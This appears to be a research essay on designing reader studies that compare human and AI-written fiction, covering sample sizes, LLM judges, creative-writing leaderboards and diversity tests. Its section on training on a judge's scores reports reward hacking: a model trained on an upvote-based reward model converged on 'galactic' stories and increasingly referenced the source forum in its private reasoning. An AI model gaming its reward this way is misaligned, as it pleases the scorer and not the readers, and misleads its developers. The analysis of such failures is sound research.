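The tests that could separate the effects of training, material and process all rely on people reading stories and saying which they enjoyed. Some choices researchers make in designing these tests can change the result by more than the differences that experiments report, which probably explains much of the conflict between studies.

### Choices that change the result

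The result depends heavily on which human writers are chosen and how many human stories are included. In one of the datasets that Marco and colleagues combined, literature students judged 60 stories by models and only five by people, all from one prompt, so one very good or very bad human story could have changed the result substantially.

Researchers also have to decide how to prompt the model. For the New York Times quiz, the makers showed Claude Opus 4.5 each human passage and asked it to "craft its own version using its own voice", according to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*. Readers were evenly split between Claude's version of a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and the original, but McCarthy had supplied the scene. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, researchers usually send a single generic prompt, whereas many real users describe the story they want in detail.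 Generic prompts show what a casual user gets, so testing what the model can do with help requires detailed ones.

Researchers can also test a model's first story or choose one from many. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A program trained on readers' votes chose the best and worst, and paid readers preferred the one it ranked best 56.4% of the time. That is a small preference for the best of 64 stories over the worst, either because the program's rankings differ from readers' or because the stories were much alike. But it is larger than the 54% to 46% margin in the quiz.

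Readers can prefer a text simply because it is longer. On Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where people post stories in answer to prompts, Fein and colleagues found that the more popular story in a pair was the longer one 65% of the time. They balanced the lengths before using the data, and a reader experiment should do the same. Some faults also don't show up in short texts. Surge AI, a company that collects human judgements of model output, describes a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, and says that casual voters miss such inconsistencies.

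Readers can rate each story on a scale or choose between two. People use scales differently, which adds noise to ratings. Paired choices avoid this, but they force a preference on someone who likes both stories equally, and they don't show whether the reader enjoyed either. The two kinds of result convert roughly into each other. If two stories' average ratings differ by d standard deviations and the ratings vary independently, the higher-rated story should win a share of

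Φ(d / √2)

of paired choices, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x. Appel and colleagues' gap in absorption was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to Φ(0.14), or 56%. Many of the disputed differences are about this small.

Labelling a story as AI-written lowers its ratings by something like 3% to 6%, so a labelled test and a blind test of evenly matched stories will give different results. Even in a blind test, readers can sometimes tell which stories are AI-written if they recognise a model's style. Researchers can check for this by asking readers at the end who they think wrote each story.

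Researchers' last two choices are which readers to recruit and which outcome to measure. Trained writers and ordinary graduates gave opposite judgments of the same excerpts, so an average of the two would describe neither group. Absorption can differ when enjoyment doesn't, and Abel and Johnson's readers rated a story lower when it was labelled as AI-written but offered almost as much money to read its ending. Whether people finish a text is easy to record and hard to fake. Researchers only need to let readers stop when they like, without losing pay, and note where they stop.

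### How many judgements, and how many stories

Suppose that readers really prefer one source 55% of the time. A share measured over n independent choices has a standard error of about 0.5 / √n. For an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% threshold, the five-point gap has to equal about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 rule out chance, and another 0.84 ensure that four studies in five would get that far. So

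2.8 × 0.5 / √n = 0.05

which gives n = 28², or about 780 judgements.

This assumes that every judgement is independent, but researchers usually ask each person for several. Someone who picks the model's story once is a little more likely to pick it again. If each reader gives 20 judgements and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor called the design effect:

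1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The study then needs about 1,500 judgements, from 76 readers.

Judgements of the same pair of stories are also correlated. If the human story happens to be dull, everyone who reads the pair will lean towards the model's. If r is the correlation between two people's judgements of the same pair, and k is the number of pairs, the study is worth at most k / r independent judgements, however many people take part.

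The kappa that Chakrabarty and colleagues used to measure agreement is nearly the same quantity as r. For the quality of the prompted excerpts it was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among experts. If the quiz's readers resembled the general readers, its five pairs were worth

5 / 0.08 ≈ 62

independent judgements, although more than 86,000 people took part. The margin of error around 54% would then be about 12 points either way. Sears and Weisberg's six stories leave the same kind of uncertainty.

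Detecting a 55% preference therefore takes at least 780 × 0.08, or about 62, pairs of stories with general readers, and 780 × 0.41, or about 320, with experts. A study with experts needs more stories because experts agree with each other more, so each additional expert mostly repeats the others' verdicts and adds little information.

Both kinds of clustering can go into one approximate design effect:

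1 + 19 × 0.05 + (readers per pair − 1) × 0.08

The table shows what it implies for general readers who give 20 judgements each.

| Pairs of stories | Judgements needed | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 100 | About 3,900 | 197 |
| 200 | About 2,100 | 107 |
| 400 | About 1,700 | 87 |

Adding pairs beyond 200 saves little. Stronger preferences are much easier to detect. If experts again chose the prompted models' text only 27% of the time, fewer than 40 independent judgements would be enough to detect the preference.

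### A study that could settle the main disagreements

Such a study could start with 200 story premises and collect four stories of about 1,500 words for each:

- one by an amateur writer
- one by an author who has published in literary magazines
- a leading model's first answer to a plain request
- the best of 20 attempts by the same model with a careful prompt, as chosen by an editor

The amateur's story and the plain request represent everyday writing, and the other two are closer to each side's best. All the stories should be new, so that the human ones can't have been in the model's training data.

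Each reader would compare human and model stories written from the same premise. The four human-model combinations would need 2,100 judgements each, or about 430 general readers judging 20 pairs each. Twenty pairs contain 60,000 words, which take four hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the general readers would spend about 1,700 hours in total. A group of trained readers would judge the same pairs. Further groups would see true labels saying whether a person or a model wrote each story, to show how much knowing the author matters for these stories. All readers would choose between the stories in each pair, rate how absorbed they were, and be free to abandon a story. Some would also make an offer to read a story's ending, as in Abel and Johnson's experiment.

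If general readers preferred the stories a model wrote from a plain request to the amateurs' stories but not to the published authors' stories, most of the conflict between past studies would come from comparing models with human writers of different skill. If they preferred the model's stories to both, the claim that ordinary readers like model prose would have much stronger support than it does now. If trained readers rejected even the model stories the editor picked, including those they had mistaken for human work, the critics would have their best evidence so far.

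The hardest part may be ensuring that the human writers and raters don't use AI. Writers can secretly use a model, and Branwen warns in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that paid raters increasingly use AI for their judgements. The writers would probably have to work under supervision.

### Letting a model do the judging

A language model can score thousands of stories overnight, so researchers and developers often use one in place of readers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether this works. The study used 100 human stories from the WritingPrompts forum and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which each wrote 20 from other prompts on the forum. In total, 115 people gave 441 sets of ratings, scoring 11 qualities from 1 to 5. Llama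 3.3 70B, a Meta model, scored the same stories on the same qualities, one quality at a time. Neither the people nor Llama was told who had written each story.

| Quality | Readers on human stories | Readers on model stories | Llama on human stories | Llama on model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
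| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two sets of stories similarly, with significant differences only in elaboration and authenticity, both in the models' favour. Llama rated the model stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and on six of them it gave every model story a perfect 5.

The human half of this experiment has several flaws. Each story got only about 2.2 ratings, and the human and model stories answered different prompts. With 11 tests, at least one false positive is fairly likely, and the authenticity result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Most seriously, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who chose the Italian version of a human story read a model's sentences, which may have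 made the two sets seem more alike than they were.

Llama's scores also matched readers' opinions poorly within the human stories. Their rank correlation with readers' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Noise in the human ratings explains some of this. If two readers' scores typically correlate at 0.2, even a judge that perfectly matched the average reader would score only about 0.4 on this measure against 2.2 readers per story. Llama's 0.31 for elaboration would then be fairly good, but its 0.01 for surprise would still be no better than guessing.

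Models newer than Llama 3.3 also judge prose oddly. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich gave OpenAI's models three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain past a surveillance camera, then versions with more and more noir atmosphere, bodily imagery and technical jargon. The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, gave high marks even to near-gibberish such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge replied that people have similar blind spots.

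LLM judges do better when people wrote both stories. Fein and colleagues compared the judges' choices with upvotes on the forum. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular of two human stories 73% of the time. Smaller open models did so 56% to 60% of the time, not far above chance. A judge could therefore be fairly useful for ranking human stories and still favour a model's story over a person's.

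### Leaderboards and training on a judge's scores

A leaderboard based on Llama's scores would show the models easily beating human writers, which is not what the readers found. It also could not rank the models against one another on the six qualities where all their stories got a 5. Asking a judge to choose between two stories breaks the ties, but the judge may choose for the wrong reasons.

EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a widely used leaderboard whose grader is based on Claude 3.7, seems to have this problem. Surge AI says the grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, while a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. In one example, a user asked for a short story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model that ranked second on the leaderboard at the time put four metaphors into its first five sentences and ended its story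 years after college. Several expert judges all preferred the version by Gemini 3 Flash.

The grader favoured the overwritten story on seven of nine criteria, including coherence and avoiding clichés, and marked it down only for verbosity and "poetic overload". It evidently detected the excess, but the other criteria outweighed it. Surge AI runs a rival leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, and its phrase "as little as" suggests that it quoted its worst figure, so 43% is probably not typical. The example is still useful because the experts' complaints are specific and anyone can check them against the story. Hemingway-bench avoids the problem of an LLM judge by using over 5,000 blind comparisons by professional writers. But the writers compare models only with one another, so the benchmark can't show whether people would rather read human writing.

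A judge's flaws do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's scores, as it can a reward model's. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdicts and reports "excellence" rates of 92% to 97% on three measures, better than GPT-4o. Readers will enjoy the output of such training only as far as the judge shares their taste. Heilig adds that when models judge one another's work during development, a quirk like the preference for nonsense can pass from one version to the next.

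A reward model built from human votes can be reliable on stories that people have already written and still fail on stories from a language model trained to score well on it. Baldo and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model that Fein and colleagues had built from Reddit upvotes, and eventually nearly all the language model's stories contained the word "galactic". That reward model matches readers' choices 78% of the time, better than any LLM judge Fein and colleagues tested. By the end of training, the language model named the WritingPrompts forum in its private reasoning in 59% of cases, up from 1% at the start. Developers would need to keep checking with fresh human readers as training goes on.

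### Why one story at a time can't show sameness

Baldo and colleagues used EQ-Bench as an outside check. As the stories converged on one galactic theme, their score fell by only about four points out of 100, because the benchmark grades each story separately. A model that wrote the same excellent story for every request would score near the top. An experiment that gives each reader one story has the same limitation, so its participants wouldn't be bothered by how many model stories feature lighthouse keepers.

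To make developers care about sameness, Branwen proposes automated tests that assess many outputs together. In the "Telephone Game", a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands that summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before the model repeats itself. In another test, models write stories that are meant to have no point, and other models try to identify the moral. The more their answers agree, the worse the score, since the stories must contain a moral anyway.

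The variety these tests measure in a model's texts depends partly on the prompts. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), giving a model an individual author's biography with each request lowered the average similarity between its texts from 0.682 to 0.580, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. Texts written from the same biography had a similarity of 0.71.

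Automated tests also can't show whether readers mind repetition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes a group of ChatGPT users it calls infinite story demanders, who repeatedly ask for the same or nearly the same story for long periods. Many people also read detective series for their familiarity.

*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports the closest published test of a practised reader. It gave a language model several detective stories that one model had written, then a new story by that same model, and asked the reader to name the culprit. About 90% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories used the same name for the culprit, so a reader who knows the earlier stories hardly needs the clues. But much of the "experienced" reader's improvement over the ordinary reader appeared even when it had seen no earlier stories, perhaps because the two had different instructions. A test with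 people needs a control for this kind of effect.

In such a test, each person would read one unlabeled story a day for 30 days. Some would read stories by a single model, some by a single human author, and some by different human authors. The single-author group is needed because human writers repeat themselves too. Researchers should use several models and perhaps 20 authors, since one author can't represent all authors. The model's prompts should resemble those of ordinary users, without a new biography each time. Each reader should get the stories in a different random order, so that ratings don't fall just because the later stories are worse.

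Each reader would make five blind choices between a new model story and a new human one in the first days, and five more at the end. If practice lowered the model's share of these choices from 55% to 45%, detecting the drop would take about 390 independent choices at each point, or roughly 100 readers making five choices each after accounting for clustering. Showing that the drop is larger than a comparison group's would take about twice as many readers in each group.

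Readers would also have to be free to quit, and the researchers would treat quitting as an outcome. Those who tire of a source soonest are the most likely to quit, so comparing only the readers who stayed for all 30 days would understate the boredom the test is meant to measure.
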